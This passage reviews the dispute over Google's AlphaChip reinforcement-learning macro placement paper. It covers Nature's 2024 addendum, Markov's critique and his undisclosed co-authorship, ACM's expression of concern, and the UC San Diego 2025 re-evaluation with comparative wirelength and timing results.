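The two sides may be describing different uses. Google DeepMind says the agent trains on blocks from previous TPU generations, including memory controllers and network blocks, before it works on current ones. A new memory controller may closely resemble the old one, so this training could help Google's chip team a good deal. A company with a different family of chips, or a researcher testing an unfamiliar processor, might benefit much less. The 2021 paper claimed more broadly that the agent learns to place unfamiliar blocks.

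Goldie and colleagues also dispute the suggestion that Google's code did not support pre-training. They say pre-training just means running the method on several designs, which was always possible. This is true in principle, but outsiders had neither Google's designs nor its instructions. Cheng and colleagues report that Google has since released scripts for pre-training and fine-tuning.

The AlphaChip authors complain that the first UC San Diego study used far fewer machines than the *Nature* experiments. They expect that matching the original setup would have improved its results.

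This does not meet the critics' own complaint about computing, which is that the paper's six-hour figure leaves out pre-training.

### The released checkpoint and use in later chips

The checkpoint is a file of the network's settings after pre-training. It finally let outsiders start from a pre-trained agent supplied by Google, as the paper's main experiments had done. It was the most useful thing Google offered in 2024 to people who wanted to test the method. Cheng and colleagues date its release to August of that year, a month before the announcement.

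Google did not release the designs it used to train the checkpoint. Markov warns that nobody can tell whether they included a test circuit. Training on a test circuit would give the agent an unfair advantage, a problem known as data contamination.

The risk is highest for well-known public designs such as Ariane, and lower for versions that the UC San Diego team built after the checkpoint came out. Contamination would also normally improve the agent's results, so it could cast doubt on a good result but would not explain a poor one.

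According to Cheng and colleagues, the addendum also refers to "blocks with over 500 macros". MemPool Group, the largest of the three processor designs in the first UC San Diego study, has 324. If the method works well on blocks with over 500, it can handle harder problems than outsiders had tested it on, but those blocks are private.

The authors also point to later use of the method, which Google DeepMind says produced layouts for three generations of TPU and for Google's Axion processors. Google's chip engineers evidently found some of its layouts good enough to build. Without the alternatives they rejected for comparison, though, we can't tell from this use whether a commercial tool or a better annealer would have done as well.

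### What the addendum answered

The table sets the main complaints about missing information against what Google or the authors provided by the end of September 2024.

| Complaint | Response | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The paper did not mention the starting positions | The authors acknowledged them | A test without them on the original five blocks |
| Outsiders had no pre-trained agent | Google released a checkpoint | The designs used to train it |
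| The test blocks were private | None | The five blocks, or versions with the confidential parts removed |
| Nobody could inspect the annealing baseline | None | Google's annealing code |
| The paper had no results on standard public test suites | Nothing new since a separate 2021 article | Comparisons with older methods on modern public designs |

Cheng and colleagues wrote that as of November 2025 neither the data nor the code behind the *Nature* results was fully available. Outsiders can now run AlphaChip from a pre-trained checkpoint, but they still cannot repeat the comparisons in the 2021 paper.

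The editor's note had questioned those comparisons. The TPU v6 experiment compares two versions of Google's method, so it doesn't show whether the method beats human engineers, RePlAce or annealing. Google DeepMind's announcement includes a chart of average wirelength savings over the TPU team's own layouts. But readers cannot check an average for private blocks, and shorter wires do not necessarily make a chip faster or reduce its power use.

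*Nature*'s editors may have seen better evidence in confidence. If so, they have not told readers what it was.

### Whether Nature rejected the allegations

Goldie and colleagues write that *Nature* investigated Markov's concerns, found them "entirely without merit" and published an addendum "upholding our work". In a later letter to *Communications of the ACM*, they said that *Nature* had already found the fraud allegations to be without merit. Markov maintains that the addendum addressed none of the major concerns. The publisher ACM later placed his own article under investigation.

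*Nature*'s decision to publish an addendum supports the authors up to a point. Editors who believed that the results were fabricated, or that the main conclusion no longer held, would hardly have published one and removed their warning. *Nature* therefore probably did not find fraud.

But a journal can find no fraud without having examined the allegation and rejected it. The quoted sentence from Ziemelis does not mention fraud, and neither did the editor's note. Journals usually leave findings of misconduct to an author's employer, which in this case was Google, and no court ruled on the allegation. The only public evidence that *Nature* investigated it and reached a conclusion is the authors' own account.

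The authors probably also describe the inquiry too narrowly when they say it was into Markov's concerns. *Nature* was examining the paper by March 2023, and Markov did not post his critique until June. He could have contacted the journal earlier, but it could also have been responding to the UC San Diego results and Chatterjee's court filings, which were already public.

Markov also overstates his case. Critics had complained for two years about the undisclosed starting positions and the missing pre-trained agent, and the authors responded to both complaints. His objection is stronger on the baselines, because *Nature* let the paper's claims about human engineers, RePlAce and annealing stand without publishing new evidence for them.

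There is no sign of any further correction, expression of concern or retraction up to December 2026. The 2021 paper remains published with the 2022 correction and the 2024 addendum attached, and Kahng's commentary remains retracted.

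## Markov's meta-analysis and the investigation of it, 2023 to 2026

Igor Markov posted a long critique of the Google paper in June 2023, three months before *Nature* added its editor's note. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), published a revised version in late 2024. Markov called it a meta-analysis. He compared results that other groups had reported and ran no new experiments. He concluded that the *Nature* authors had used questionable research practices. They replied that he had hidden his part in one of the studies he relied on, and ACM later opened an investigation into the article.

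### From preprint to magazine article

By 17 April 2024, Markov had revised the preprint to its eighth version. He then softened some of the wording for the magazine. A heading about "ungenerous reporting" became one about "insufficient reporting", and "handicapped techniques" became "limited techniques". He also left out the statement in the preprint's abstract that no reinforcement learning method finished in the top five of a 2023 placement contest.

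The wording on fraud became stronger. The April abstract mentions that Google rebuffed internal allegations of fraud, and the abstract of *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* adds that the allegations "still stand". Chatterjee and Google settled their lawsuit between the two versions, but the article describes the suit without mentioning the settlement. The phrase is defensible because a settlement doesn't prove or disprove an allegation, but a reader could easily think the case was still going on.

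Communications of the ACM also covered the dispute in a November 2024 news story, in which the computer scientist Moshe Vardi called Google's performance claims "hype of research". The reporter asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results and got none. The story credits Markov and Patrick Madden of Binghamton University with producing data that show AlphaChip to be inferior to many other tools. This is misleading about Markov's article, which contains no data of its own.

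### How the article works

Markov starts with the doubts that an expert could have had on reading the *Nature* paper in 2021. He numbers sixteen of them: seven about unsupported claims and missing information, five about the techniques, and four about the baselines. He discusses the proxy cost separately. He then reviews the later evidence and argues that it confirmed many of the doubts.

Markov takes this evidence from three groups: the *Nature* authors and the colleagues who released their code, the Google challengers and outside co-authors who wrote *Stronger Baselines*, and the UC San Diego team. He argues that a finding deserves more trust when groups with no members in common report it, and that his conclusions have enough redundant support to hold despite "isolated mistakes".

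Some of his conclusions have much more of this support than others:

| Conclusion | *Stronger Baselines* | UC San Diego, 2023 | *Nature* authors and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing lowers the proxy cost at least as well as the agent | Yes, typically | Yes on all 17 IBM circuits and four of six newer cases | No, the agent did better |
| RePlAce beats the agent on the IBM circuits | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
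| Cadence's CMP gives shorter wires than the agent | Not tested | Yes, in all six cases | No public comparison |
| Human experts beat the agent | Not tested | Yes on the two larger designs | No, the agent matched or beat them |
| Pre-training does little for quality | Yes | Not tested | Disputed |
| The method used starting positions | Not tested | Yes | Confirmed |

Results from two groups support the conclusions about simulated annealing and RePlAce. The conclusions about human experts and commercial software rest only on UC San Diego's experiments, so a mistake in those experiments could affect both.

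A statistical meta-analysis works differently. Researchers set rules for which studies to include, take an estimate x and its standard error s from each one, and combine them so that the more precise studies count for more:

pooled estimate = Σ(x / s²) / Σ(1 / s²)

Markov's meta-analysis would be better called a critical review, because it does not combine the studies' results into a pooled estimate. If one study found that a method shortened wires by 10 percent, with a standard error of 2, and another found 20 percent, with a standard error of 4, the pooled estimate would be 12 percent. Markov could hardly have done such a calculation, because the groups measured different things on different circuits and reported most of their results without standard errors. Cheng and colleagues note that the *Stronger Baselines* experiments used an internal version of Google's code, with different benchmarks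 and metrics.

The groups are also less separate than he suggests. UC San Diego built its annealer from the description in *Stronger Baselines*, and both teams used the same 17 IBM circuits, from a test suite that Markov and a colleague had released in 2004. RePlAce beat the agent by a similar margin in both studies, which showed that a second team could repeat the result, but not that it would hold on other circuits. Markov cites the manuscript as "Bae et al.", and Sungmin Bae had co-written Google's April 2020 preprint, though not the *Nature* paper.

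Some of Markov's other evidence is weak. He writes that it is safe to conclude there was no important achievement after "evaluations and reproduction attempts at multiple chip-design and EDA companies" (EDA, electronic design automation, is the chip-design software industry). He does not name the companies or give their results, though he objects to the same kind of private evidence when it comes from Google. He also cites the 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, in which learning-based placers lagged behind older ones, but he acknowledges that it had no results for Google's method.

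### The six-hour claim

Markov's objection here is that the six-hour figure leaves out 48 hours of pre-training.

The complaint is about the headline number, since the pre-training was disclosed. Goldie and colleagues point out that the paper uses the word "pre-train" 37 times. It also gives the 48-hour figure.

The omission matters most in the comparison with annealing, where it undercuts the authors' claim that the annealer had more computing power. It matters less in the other comparisons. Even if all of the pre-training were counted toward a single block, the total of 54 hours would be very short next to the months of work that the paper attributed to its strongest baseline, according to Communications of the ACM (2023). RePlAce and CMP are faster than Google's method with or without pre-training.

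Markov's complaint about the human side of the comparison is stronger. The paper doesn't give a time for each block or break the engineers' time into stages, and Goldie and colleagues don't supply these figures in their reply.

### Area

Markov objects that the paper claims improvements in area when placement cannot change it.

The objection is correct about placement itself but goes too far, because the paper's area figures come from a later stage, where a good macro placement could reduce the number of buffers that the commercial tool adds.

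It is unclear whether Google's method reduced area. Only Block 2 showed a large reduction, and the tool may have saved area there by leaving slow paths unrepaired.

Goldie and colleagues now write that they treat area as a hard constraint and "do not optimize for it". This is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* paper, which listed area among the quantities to minimise. It also weakens the case for crediting the agent with the saving on Block 2.

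### Timing

Markov argues that, because the proxy cost does not include timing, the authors should have tested whether their timing gains exceeded the noise before claiming them. UC San Diego's repeated runs showed how large that noise can be.

Goldie and colleagues reply that machine learning often relies on proxies that are only weakly related to the real goal. They give the example of a language model, which learns by predicting the next word but is useful for much else. They add that Nvidia's researchers used similar proxy costs in AutoDMP and found that these costs did correlate with final measurements.

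They also read UC San Diego's figures as showing a "weak but positive correlation" between the proxy cost and timing. They seem to have overlooked that UC San Diego recorded slack as a negative number, which reverses the correlation's meaning. With only 15 layouts, though, the figures are poor evidence either way.

Google's method had the best worst negative slack on all five blocks in the *Nature* paper, which is hard to explain as noise. Markov has shown that the paper did not test its timing gains properly, but not that the gains were noise, and only Google has the blocks needed to find out.

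### Baselines

Markov's case is strongest on the baselines, because two teams built better annealers than the one in the *Nature* paper, and these matched or beat the agent at lowering the proxy cost. The *Nature* authors say that, with the scripts they gave Google's internal review committee, the agent beat the improved annealer. This is their best reply, but they have not published the comparison.

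Markov objects that Goldie and colleagues ran RePlAce on a clustered netlist, which it was not designed for. They say that before publication they corresponded extensively with Andrew Kahng, a co-author of RePlAce, to make sure their settings were appropriate. If so, they were probably not trying to make RePlAce look bad. But they do not say whether Kahng approved of the clustering, and as a reviewer he still had questions about how they had run the program.

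They also argue that even UC San Diego's weakened version of their method outperformed RePlAce. This oversimplifies the results, because RePlAce usually produced shorter wires on the cases it finished.

Markov overstates the results too. He writes that Google's method did not improve quality over human engineers, commercial tools or annealing, but UC San Diego's timing results were more mixed, especially on Ariane and against annealing.

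Markov's five doubts about technique are a different kind of argument. He expected the method to do badly because it places macros one at a time, works on a coarse grid and relies on old clustering and force-directed methods. Goldie and colleagues complain that he concludes the method must not work from his own beliefs about what should work. This is unfair to the article as a whole, which also cites test results, but fair about the individual techniques, because he cites no experiment that, for example, changes only the grid and measures the difference.

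### Selective reporting

In his conclusions, Markov accuses the Nature authors of "multiple variants of cherry-picking". Goldie and colleagues reply that he never describes one. He does mention that the authors reported five blocks when Google had many more, and that they compared the agent with annealing only on proxy measurements. Both facts could fit the accusation, but he doesn't connect them to it, and neither shows that the authors chose what to publish after seeing the results.

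To show that, he would need a list of every block the authors had tried, with the results. Their account of the private study from May 2020 suggests they had much more data than they published. In that study, the engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked layouts from the agent, human experts and two commercial tools, without knowing which was which. Seven other experts then reviewed the rankings. The agent produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts and then the commercial tools.

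Licence terms prevented Google from publishing the commercial results. It is less clear why the paper could not include the human comparison on all 20 blocks. *Nature* received the manuscript six months after the study, and the published table still had the five blocks from the April 2020 preprint. If the authors describe the study correctly, though, the unpublished results favoured them, whereas cherry-picking normally leaves out unfavourable results.

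### Overlap between training and test blocks

Nobody outside Google can check how similar the 20 pre-training blocks were to the five test blocks, and Markov suspects that the two sets overlapped. He bases this partly on Google's 2022 follow-up research, in which, he says, pre-training improved quality only on closely related designs.

In the body of the article, Markov writes that pre-training and testing on similar designs "could be a serious flaw". In the conclusions he calls this "likely data contamination", without having presented any new evidence. Goldie and colleagues deny any contamination and say the test blocks were held out from training.

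Both sides could be telling the truth. The authors may have kept the five test blocks out of the training set but trained on closely related blocks from the same chip family. The results would then be a poor guide to how the method performs on unfamiliar circuits.

The contamination charge also fits badly with the rest of Markov's argument. *Stronger Baselines* pre-trained the agent on the test blocks themselves, and the agent still lost to annealing. If training on the same blocks helped so little, contamination is unlikely to explain the agent's large lead over annealing in the *Nature* paper, and a weak annealer is a better explanation.

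### From missing information to misconduct

Anyone who reads the Nature paper can confirm that it omits several of the details Markov lists as missing, including the starting positions, the number of macros in each block, the engineers' time per block and repeated timing results.

Markov infers his claims about conduct from these gaps. He concludes that the paper contains "a smorgasbord of questionable practices" and that errors in conduct, analysis and reporting have undermined its integrity. He cites a general survey of machine learning research for the practices. As Goldie and colleagues point out, the survey has nothing to do with their paper, and a reader could mistake the citation for corroboration.

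Researchers can leave out information because of a page limit, commercial secrecy or carelessness, or because they want to mislead. Markov writes that it is important to "separate honest mistakes from deliberate exaggerations and misconduct", but he doesn't do this for the *Nature* paper. Doing so would have required emails, drafts or unpublished results, and the only evidence of that kind he cites is Chatterjee's lawsuit.

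Markov never states outright that the authors committed fraud. He repeats that others have alleged it and stresses that Chatterjee did so under oath. Goldie and colleagues answer by citing a sworn statement from June 2022 in which Google's investigator, Courtney Laster, said Chatterjee had told Google he had no evidence of fraud. Chatterjee contradicts this in his own sworn complaint, so the fact that he made the allegation under oath does little to show whose account is true.

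Goldie and colleagues also stretch Laster's statement. They write that Chatterjee admitted that he "had no reason to believe fraud occurred". Someone who suspects fraud but lacks evidence may well have reasons for the suspicion. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* quoted the investigator's more careful wording.

### What Markov disclosed

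In *That Chip Has Sailed* (November 2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean dismiss Markov's article as a meta-analysis of two papers besides their own, neither peer-reviewed. One was UC San Diego's 2023 paper, an invited conference paper, and they say the conference does not review those. The other, *Stronger Baselines*, was unpublished.

The objection was fair at the time, although peer review is only one way to check a result, and UC San Diego had released its scripts. A journal published the team's updated study in 2025, but *Stronger Baselines* remains unpublished.

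The more damaging charge is that Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines* and did not tell his readers. In the article he calls it one of "two separate evaluations", attributes it to "Google Team 2" and cites it as "Bae et al." with a link to an anonymous file. Goldie and colleagues call it "Markov et al." This makes his role look larger than the evidence supports, since Chatterjee and three other Google employees had started the project.

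*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* supports the charge. Markov's table lists "external coauthors" for the manuscript without naming them. He writes that both critical teams included highly cited experts, and cites a paper by "Markov et al." as an example of their work. A very attentive reader might have guessed from this that he belonged to one of the teams. At the end he thanks both teams for their "hard work and dedication to science" without mentioning that he was on one of them.

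According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov admitted his authorship when someone asked him about it on LinkedIn, and later deleted the post. He does not seem to have explained publicly why he left it out of the article.

This was a serious omission. The article's method depends on agreement between separate groups, so readers needed to know that Markov had helped produce some of the evidence he was judging. The omission matters most for the findings that only *Stronger Baselines* supports, such as those on pre-training and the private TPU blocks, and much less for UC San Diego's measurements, which readers can examine without relying on him.

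The authors also accuse Markov of hiding his job at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software that competes with their free code. Synopsys' *Explore challenges and solutions in AI chip development* describes him as a Distinguished Architect who has led the company's AI Disruption Task Force. The accusation is only partly right. Markov listed his Synopsys post on the first page of the April 2024 preprint, along with his earlier work at Google and Meta. But the text of the magazine article online on 21 September 2025 has no author biography and does not mention that he works for Synopsys.

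A vendor of commercial tools benefits if a free alternative looks bad, so readers should have been told in both places. But the commercial software Markov praises most comes from Cadence, one of Synopsys's main competitors, which makes a simple sales motive less convincing.

The preprint also has a footnote on Markov's connection to UC San Diego through Kahng, who supervised his doctoral dissertation in the 1990s. It mentions that Kahng also reviewed the *Nature* paper, but not that Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*. The magazine article omits the footnote, so its readers did not learn that Markov was on one of the two critical teams and that his former supervisor led the other.

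### The letters in Communications of the ACM

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean also complained to the magazine, which published their letter on 20 December 2024. They accused Markov of "regurgitating" unpublished arguments that had not been peer-reviewed, and of making "thinly veiled fraud allegations". The latter phrase describes the article better than *That Chip Has Sailed* did when it said he had "published baseless allegations of fraud".

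James Larus, the magazine's editor-in-chief, responded by publicly inviting Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical answer to the critiques for peer review. The offer was reasonable, since they had complained that Markov relied on work without peer review but had published their own reply as an unreviewed preprint. Reviewers could have asked them for the scripts they gave Google's committee, or for results on public designs.

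There is no sign that the authors took up the invitation. They may have felt that a third review was unnecessary after two by *Nature*. The invitation also did not address the complaint that Markov had concealed his authorship, which was a matter for the magazine rather than technical reviewers.

### ACM's expression of concern

ACM later put an expression of concern at the top of Markov's article, stating that an investigation is under way "regarding the content and transparency of disclosure for this article". The notice was absent on 21 September 2025 and in place in 2026, so ACM added it at least ten months after AlphaChip's authors first publicly accused Markov of hiding his co-authorship. Markov had criticised *Nature* in the same article for being slow to enforce its policies.

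The wording does not make clear whether ACM is investigating both the article's content and the transparency of its disclosures, or only the disclosures, meaning what Markov disclosed and how openly. The second reading fits the authors' complaint better, but under the first, ACM would also be reviewing his technical claims.

An expression of concern warns readers that an article may have a problem, without finding that it does. ACM has not publicly identified any number or technical argument in the article as wrong. If ACM decides that Markov should have disclosed more, it could correct the article by adding a statement of his interests, or retract it.

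The notice applies only to Markov's article, not to UC San Diego's papers. A retraction would not change the wire lengths and timing results that the UC San Diego team measured, or supply the information missing from the *Nature* paper. Even if ACM cleared Markov completely, his claims about cherry-picking and contamination would still lack sufficient evidence.

ACM had announced no outcome that is publicly known by December 2026.

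## The updated assessment of 2025: the authors' objections put to the test

Markov had relied heavily on the UC San Diego experiments of 2023, and the Google authors aimed most of their technical reply at them. Goldie and Mirhoseini published their first objections in March 2023 and, with Jeff Dean, set them out at length in November 2024. The UC San Diego team then reran its study with most of the changes the Google authors had wanted, and an engineering journal accepted the new version in December 2025. Pre-training helped Google's agent on the harder designs, but the agent still did worse than simulated annealing, human experts and a commercial tool on most measures.

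### The objections and the first answers

Goldie and colleagues' main objection was that the team had not pre-trained the agent. They consider learning from earlier chips the method's key advantage, so in their view the team had tested a different and inferior method.

They also objected that the team had used less computing power than the *Nature* experiments. The team had run 26 collection jobs, the programs that try out layouts for the agent to learn from, instead of 512, and had used eight GPUs instead of 16.

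Another complaint was that the team had stopped training too early. A network's training error usually falls and then levels off, and researchers normally wait for that before judging the network. The team had posted error curves for four of its six cases. According to Goldie and colleagues, two of the runs had diverged, meaning the error jumped instead of settling, and the other two were still improving when training stopped.

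The 2023 tests used 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below. At the smaller sizes, factories often print one layer of wires in several passes, and congestion sets in at a lower density. Goldie and colleagues wrote that the proxy cost might need different weights for older technologies. They also complained that the study had not been peer-reviewed and that its team had not supplied the netlists behind the 45-nanometre results despite more than ten requests.

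Two days after the 2023 statement, Kahng wrote that the project's online questions and answers covered every concern he knew of, including pre-training. The team's best argument came from Google's own developers, who had reported in *Circuit training at scale with Ariane RISC-V* that training from scratch did as well as the paper's pre-trained agent and that using fewer collection jobs only slows training.

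However, the developers were describing proxy costs on Ariane, an easy design, so their note didn't show that an agent could do without pre-training on a harder one. They also wrote in *Circuit Training* that pre-training had given better results on Ariane when the paper came out, before they improved the code.

The complaint about early stopping is partly a matter of units. Goldie and colleagues counted training steps, which are single adjustments to the network, and considered 160,000 to 350,000 steps too few. Google's own runs on Ariane stopped after about 107,000. The number of steps depends on the design, because the agent makes one decision per macro:

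steps per iteration = layouts × (macros + 1) × passes over the data / batch size

Google's published settings for Ariane give 1,024 × 134 × 4 / 1,024 = 536 steps per iteration, or 107,200 over the 200 iterations that Google ran. The same 200 iterations would take about 177,000 steps on BlackParrot and 260,000 on MemPool Group. The disputed runs on those designs had 160,000 and 250,000 steps, close to those figures. The disputed run on Ariane had more than three times as many steps as Google's.

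So the team had roughly followed the public guidance, but that guidance was written for Ariane and may not suit harder designs. An agent still improving when training stops could also probably have done better with more training.

### What the team changed

For the updated study, Cheng and colleagues used Google's code from February 2025, two and a half years newer than the version in their first study. They trained the agent from scratch on every design. They also fine-tuned the checkpoint, the pre-trained network Google had released in August 2024. For the Ariane designs, they pre-trained their own network too.

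The UCSD team increased the collection jobs from 26 to 256, spread over five servers, but kept eight GPUs. There are good reasons to think eight were enough. Goldie and colleagues cite a 2022 Google experiment in which more GPUs produced better layouts, but that experiment used at most eight. Its authors credited the gain mainly to processing 1,024 examples at a time, and the UCSD team used that batch size, as the *Nature* experiments had. *Circuit Training* also reports that its improved code needs half the GPU resources. However, UCSD acknowledges in the instructions published with its run scripts that the number of GPUs affects the outcome, so 16 might still help somewhat.

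The team allowed up to 400 iterations instead of 200 and kept the best layout from each run. When a run diverged, the team normally tried at least twice more before recording a failure.

The team doubled the iterations from 200 to 400 but may have halved the number of layouts attempted in training. In the newer code, each iteration contains 256 attempts by default, down from 1,024. If the team kept that default, the total fell to about 102,000. Google said the smaller default helps the agent converge and improves the final result, so the new runs were not necessarily undertrained.

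To answer the complaint about old technologies, the team added ASAP7, an open academic 7-nanometre technology from Arizona State University and Arm. The team laid out Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group in three technologies each, for a total of nine main cases. It also converted Google's 7-nanometre version of Ariane into standard design files and built larger test designs from two and four copies of it.

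Goldie and colleagues had suspected that the team introduced errors when it reimplemented parts of the method. In the new study, the team used its own version of the scoring program only inside the annealer and computed every layout's final score with Google's compiled program.

They had also called it unreasonable to compare their method with commercial software released years later. The team dropped AutoDMP, which did come later, and tried three versions of Cadence's CMP on the 7-nanometre Ariane. The oldest, from 2019, used 0.880 metres of wire, compared with 0.844 metres for the newest version and 1.015 metres for Google's pre-trained agent. A commercial tool that predates the *Nature* paper therefore used less wire than the agent Google released in 2024.

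The new study went through two rounds of peer review at *IEEE Transactions on Computer-Aided Design*, which answers the objection about review.

### The improved annealer

The team also strengthened the simulated annealing program. In 2023 it had run 320 separate searches and kept the best layout, so most of the computing went into searches that had fallen behind. The new version uses "go with the winners", a 1994 technique that periodically abandons weak searches and continues from copies of the strong ones.

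It works as follows:

1. The program starts 80 searches. Half begin with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the block, and half with the macros packed in from one corner. Each search shuffles macros of equal size in its own random way.
2. Each search makes random changes and accepts or rejects them by the usual annealing rule. It picks a swap, shift, move or shuffle with a probability of 24 percent each, and a flip with a probability of 4 percent. One iteration has 20 changes for every macro in the design.
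3. After each iteration, the program multiplies the temperature by exp(ln(T_min / T_0) / N), where N is the total number of iterations. The temperature starts at T_0 = 0.005 and ends at T_min = 0.00000001.
4. After each tenth of the run, the program ranks the 80 layouts by proxy cost. It keeps the best eight and copies them over the others, so that ten searches continue from each.
5. The copies soon differ again, because every search makes its own random choices. The program repeats the ranking nine times in all.
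6. At the end, Google's scoring program evaluates the best layout from each search, and the annealer returns the one with the lowest proxy cost.

On Ariane, the program runs for 18,000 iterations, so each search tries about 48 million changes (18,000 × 20 × 133). The temperature falls by a factor of about 3.7 between successive rankings. Early on, a search often accepts a change that raises the cost by half a percent, but by the end it accepts almost no change that raises the cost.

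The new annealer runs on a single server with a quarter as many threads as the old one. At 45 nanometres, it reached a lower proxy cost than the old one on two of the three designs. The largest gain was on MemPool Group, where the proxy cost fell from 1.489 to 1.175. With the same random seed, the annealer produces the same layout every time, which made its results easy for others to check. Cheng and colleagues thank several researchers, including Sung-Kyu Lim, MinGyu Park and Stephan Held, for independently replicating the annealing results.

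### Results in nine cases

Annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and Google's agent did so in the other three, all on MemPool Group, the largest of the three designs. As in 2023, the annealer had far less time on that design, at most 12 hours, compared with about 90 or more for the agent.

CMP produced the shortest routed wires in every case except Ariane at 45 nanometres, where annealing's were 2 percent shorter. Its wires were 9 to 34 percent shorter than the pre-trained agent's. These are the results for two of the new 7-nanometre cases:

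| Placer | Ariane: wirelength (m) | Ariane: TNS (ns) | BlackParrot: wirelength (m) | BlackParrot: TNS (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agent, from scratch | 1.03 | −184 | 11.4 | −2,044 |
| Google's agent, from the checkpoint | 1.01 | −105 | 8.9 | −1,449 |
| Annealing | 0.89 | −141 | 7.3 | −425 |
| RePlAce | 0.92 | −124 | 6.7 | −590 |
| CMP | 0.84 | −146 | 6.1 | −240 |
| Human | 1.18 | −82 | 6.5 | −357 |

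If older technologies had put the agent at a disadvantage in 2023, it should have done relatively better here. It didn't on BlackParrot, where its wires were 46 percent longer than CMP's. The results on Ariane were closer, as they had been in the older technologies.

CMP may have had an advantage over the other programs. The team used CMP's macro positions when it synthesised each netlist, so the synthesis tool adapted the circuit to CMP's layout before any other program received it. Nobody has measured how much this matters. Any such advantage can't explain why human experts and annealing also beat the agent, because they worked from the same netlist as the agent.

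The human experts had better TNS than the pre-trained agent in all nine cases. On BlackParrot and MemPool Group, they won on every final measurement in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the agent won only on standard-cell area, which was 0.05 percent smaller.

The agent compares best with annealing on timing. Cheng and colleagues write that the pre-trained agent had better TNS in six of nine cases, but their results table supports at most five. One of those wins is partly due to chance. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, the table lists −141 nanoseconds for annealing and −105 for the agent, but −141 was the worst result from ten annealing seeds, which averaged −94. On these numbers, neither method has a clear lead in timing.

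A 2024 version of RePlAce finished all nine cases, each in under an hour on one processor. Its wires were shorter than the pre-trained agent's in six cases, and its TNS was better in at least five. On these designs, Goldie and Mirhoseini's 2023 statement that they outperformed RePlAce "then and we outperform it now" no longer holds. These results are only weak evidence about the comparison in the *Nature* paper, which used a version from January 2020.

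### BlackParrot at 45 nanometres

BlackParrot, the four-core processor with 220 macros, is a useful example because the methods differ so much in both quality and cost.

| Placer | Routed wirelength (m) | TNS (ns) | Proxy cost | Hours | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agent, from scratch | 47.8 | −1,203 | 1.057 | 56.8 | 19,068 |
| Google's agent, from the checkpoint | 33.2 | −1,487 | 0.970 | 64.0 | 21,507 |
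| Annealing | 28.9 | −3,013 | 0.878 | 11.2 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | −868 | 1.151 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| CMP | 23.1 | −356 | 1.024 | 0.33 | 2.64 |
| Human | 25.9 | −322 | 1.263 | under 12 | not applicable |

The *Nature* paper counts one GPU as ten CPUs. At that rate, eight GPUs and 256 collection jobs equal 336 CPUs, which over 64.01 hours comes to about 21,500 CPU-hours. That is 24 times as much as annealing used and roughly 8,000 times as much as CMP. At the Google Cloud prices the team quotes from March 2025, fine-tuning the agent would cost about $2,100 and annealing about $36. Neither figure includes the pre-training Google did to produce the checkpoint.

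The 64 hours are not directly comparable with the six hours in the *Nature* abstract. With fewer collection jobs, the team's training on Ariane ran about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's. If the same ratio applied to BlackParrot, Google's setup would need about 25 hours for the same training.

Pre-training shortened the agent's wires by 31 percent on this design, but they were still 43 percent longer than CMP's and 28 percent longer than the human experts'.

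The proxy cost predicted timing poorly here. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost of the six and the worst TNS, while the human experts had the highest proxy cost and the best TNS.

### Google's Ariane and larger copies of it

Google's released version of Ariane can be used to check whether the team ran the agent properly. Google's best published run on it has a proxy cost of 0.787, where lower is better. The team reached 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 from the checkpoint, so it is hard to argue that a faulty setup explains its results, at least on Ariane.

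Annealing reached 0.750 on the same design. The files lack the information needed to route the wires or analyse timing, so the team compared HPWL after placing the standard cells. HPWL was 0.939 metres for the pre-trained agent, 0.931 for the human layout, 0.804 for annealing and 0.745 for CMP.

The team built the larger copies partly to test the addendum's claim about blocks with more than 500 macros. Four copies of Ariane have 532. Ideally, a program should need four times as much wire for four copies as for one. The team measured the excess as

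α(k) = HPWL of k copies / (k × HPWL of one copy) − 1

For the pre-trained agent and four copies, this is

3,893,091 / (4 × 938,528) − 1 ≈ 0.037

with lengths in micrometres, so the agent used 3.7 percent more wire than it would have by repeating its single-copy layout. Annealing had an excess of 6.4 percent and the human layout 2.8 percent. RePlAce came in 2.2 percent below the target.

By this measure, the agent scales to a larger design slightly better than annealing does, which supports the addendum's claim. The annealer ran for fewer iterations on the larger design, which probably worsened its result. Its wires were still 12 percent shorter than the agent's, and it took 10 hours, compared with 189 for the agent. Four copies of one small processor may also be easier or harder to place than a real block with 500 different macros.

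Without pre-training, the agent failed this test. Its HPWL was 52 percent above the ideal with two copies, and with four it learned nothing in three attempts.

### Unstable training

Some runs failed for no apparent reason. On Ariane in the 12-nanometre technology, the team started the agent twice on the same machine with the same software, netlist and random seed; one run converged and the other diverged. On the 7-nanometre MemPool Group, one of the two versions of the agent never converged. Anyone using the method would have to allow time for restarts.

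The team also repeated the 7-nanometre Ariane experiment nine times from scratch, with three seeds, and compared the results with the ten annealing runs.

| Average (standard deviation) | Agent from scratch, 9 runs | Annealing, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost | 0.949 (0.010) | 0.926 (0.010) |
| Routed wirelength (m) | 1.008 (0.015) | 0.898 (0.005) |
| WNS (ps) | −136 (30) | −105 (21) |
| TNS (ns) | −160 (88) | −94 (33) |

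The differences in proxy cost and wirelength are far too large to be due to chance. The difference in TNS is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Cheng and colleagues conclude that annealing and human experts beat the latest AlphaChip by statistically significant margins. Their repeated runs support this conclusion for annealing compared with an agent trained from scratch on one design. They did not publish similar repeated runs for the pre-trained agent, the version Goldie and colleagues care about.

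Clustering adds more randomness because Google's clustering step uses a version of hMETIS that gives different clusters on each run. As a result, the team can no longer recreate the clustered netlists from its own 2023 study, which partly supports the complaint that outsiders couldn't reproduce those results. The team has since written a version that accepts a seed. When it changed only the clustering seed and kept the same annealer, total negative slack (TNS) ranged from −73 to −220 nanoseconds.

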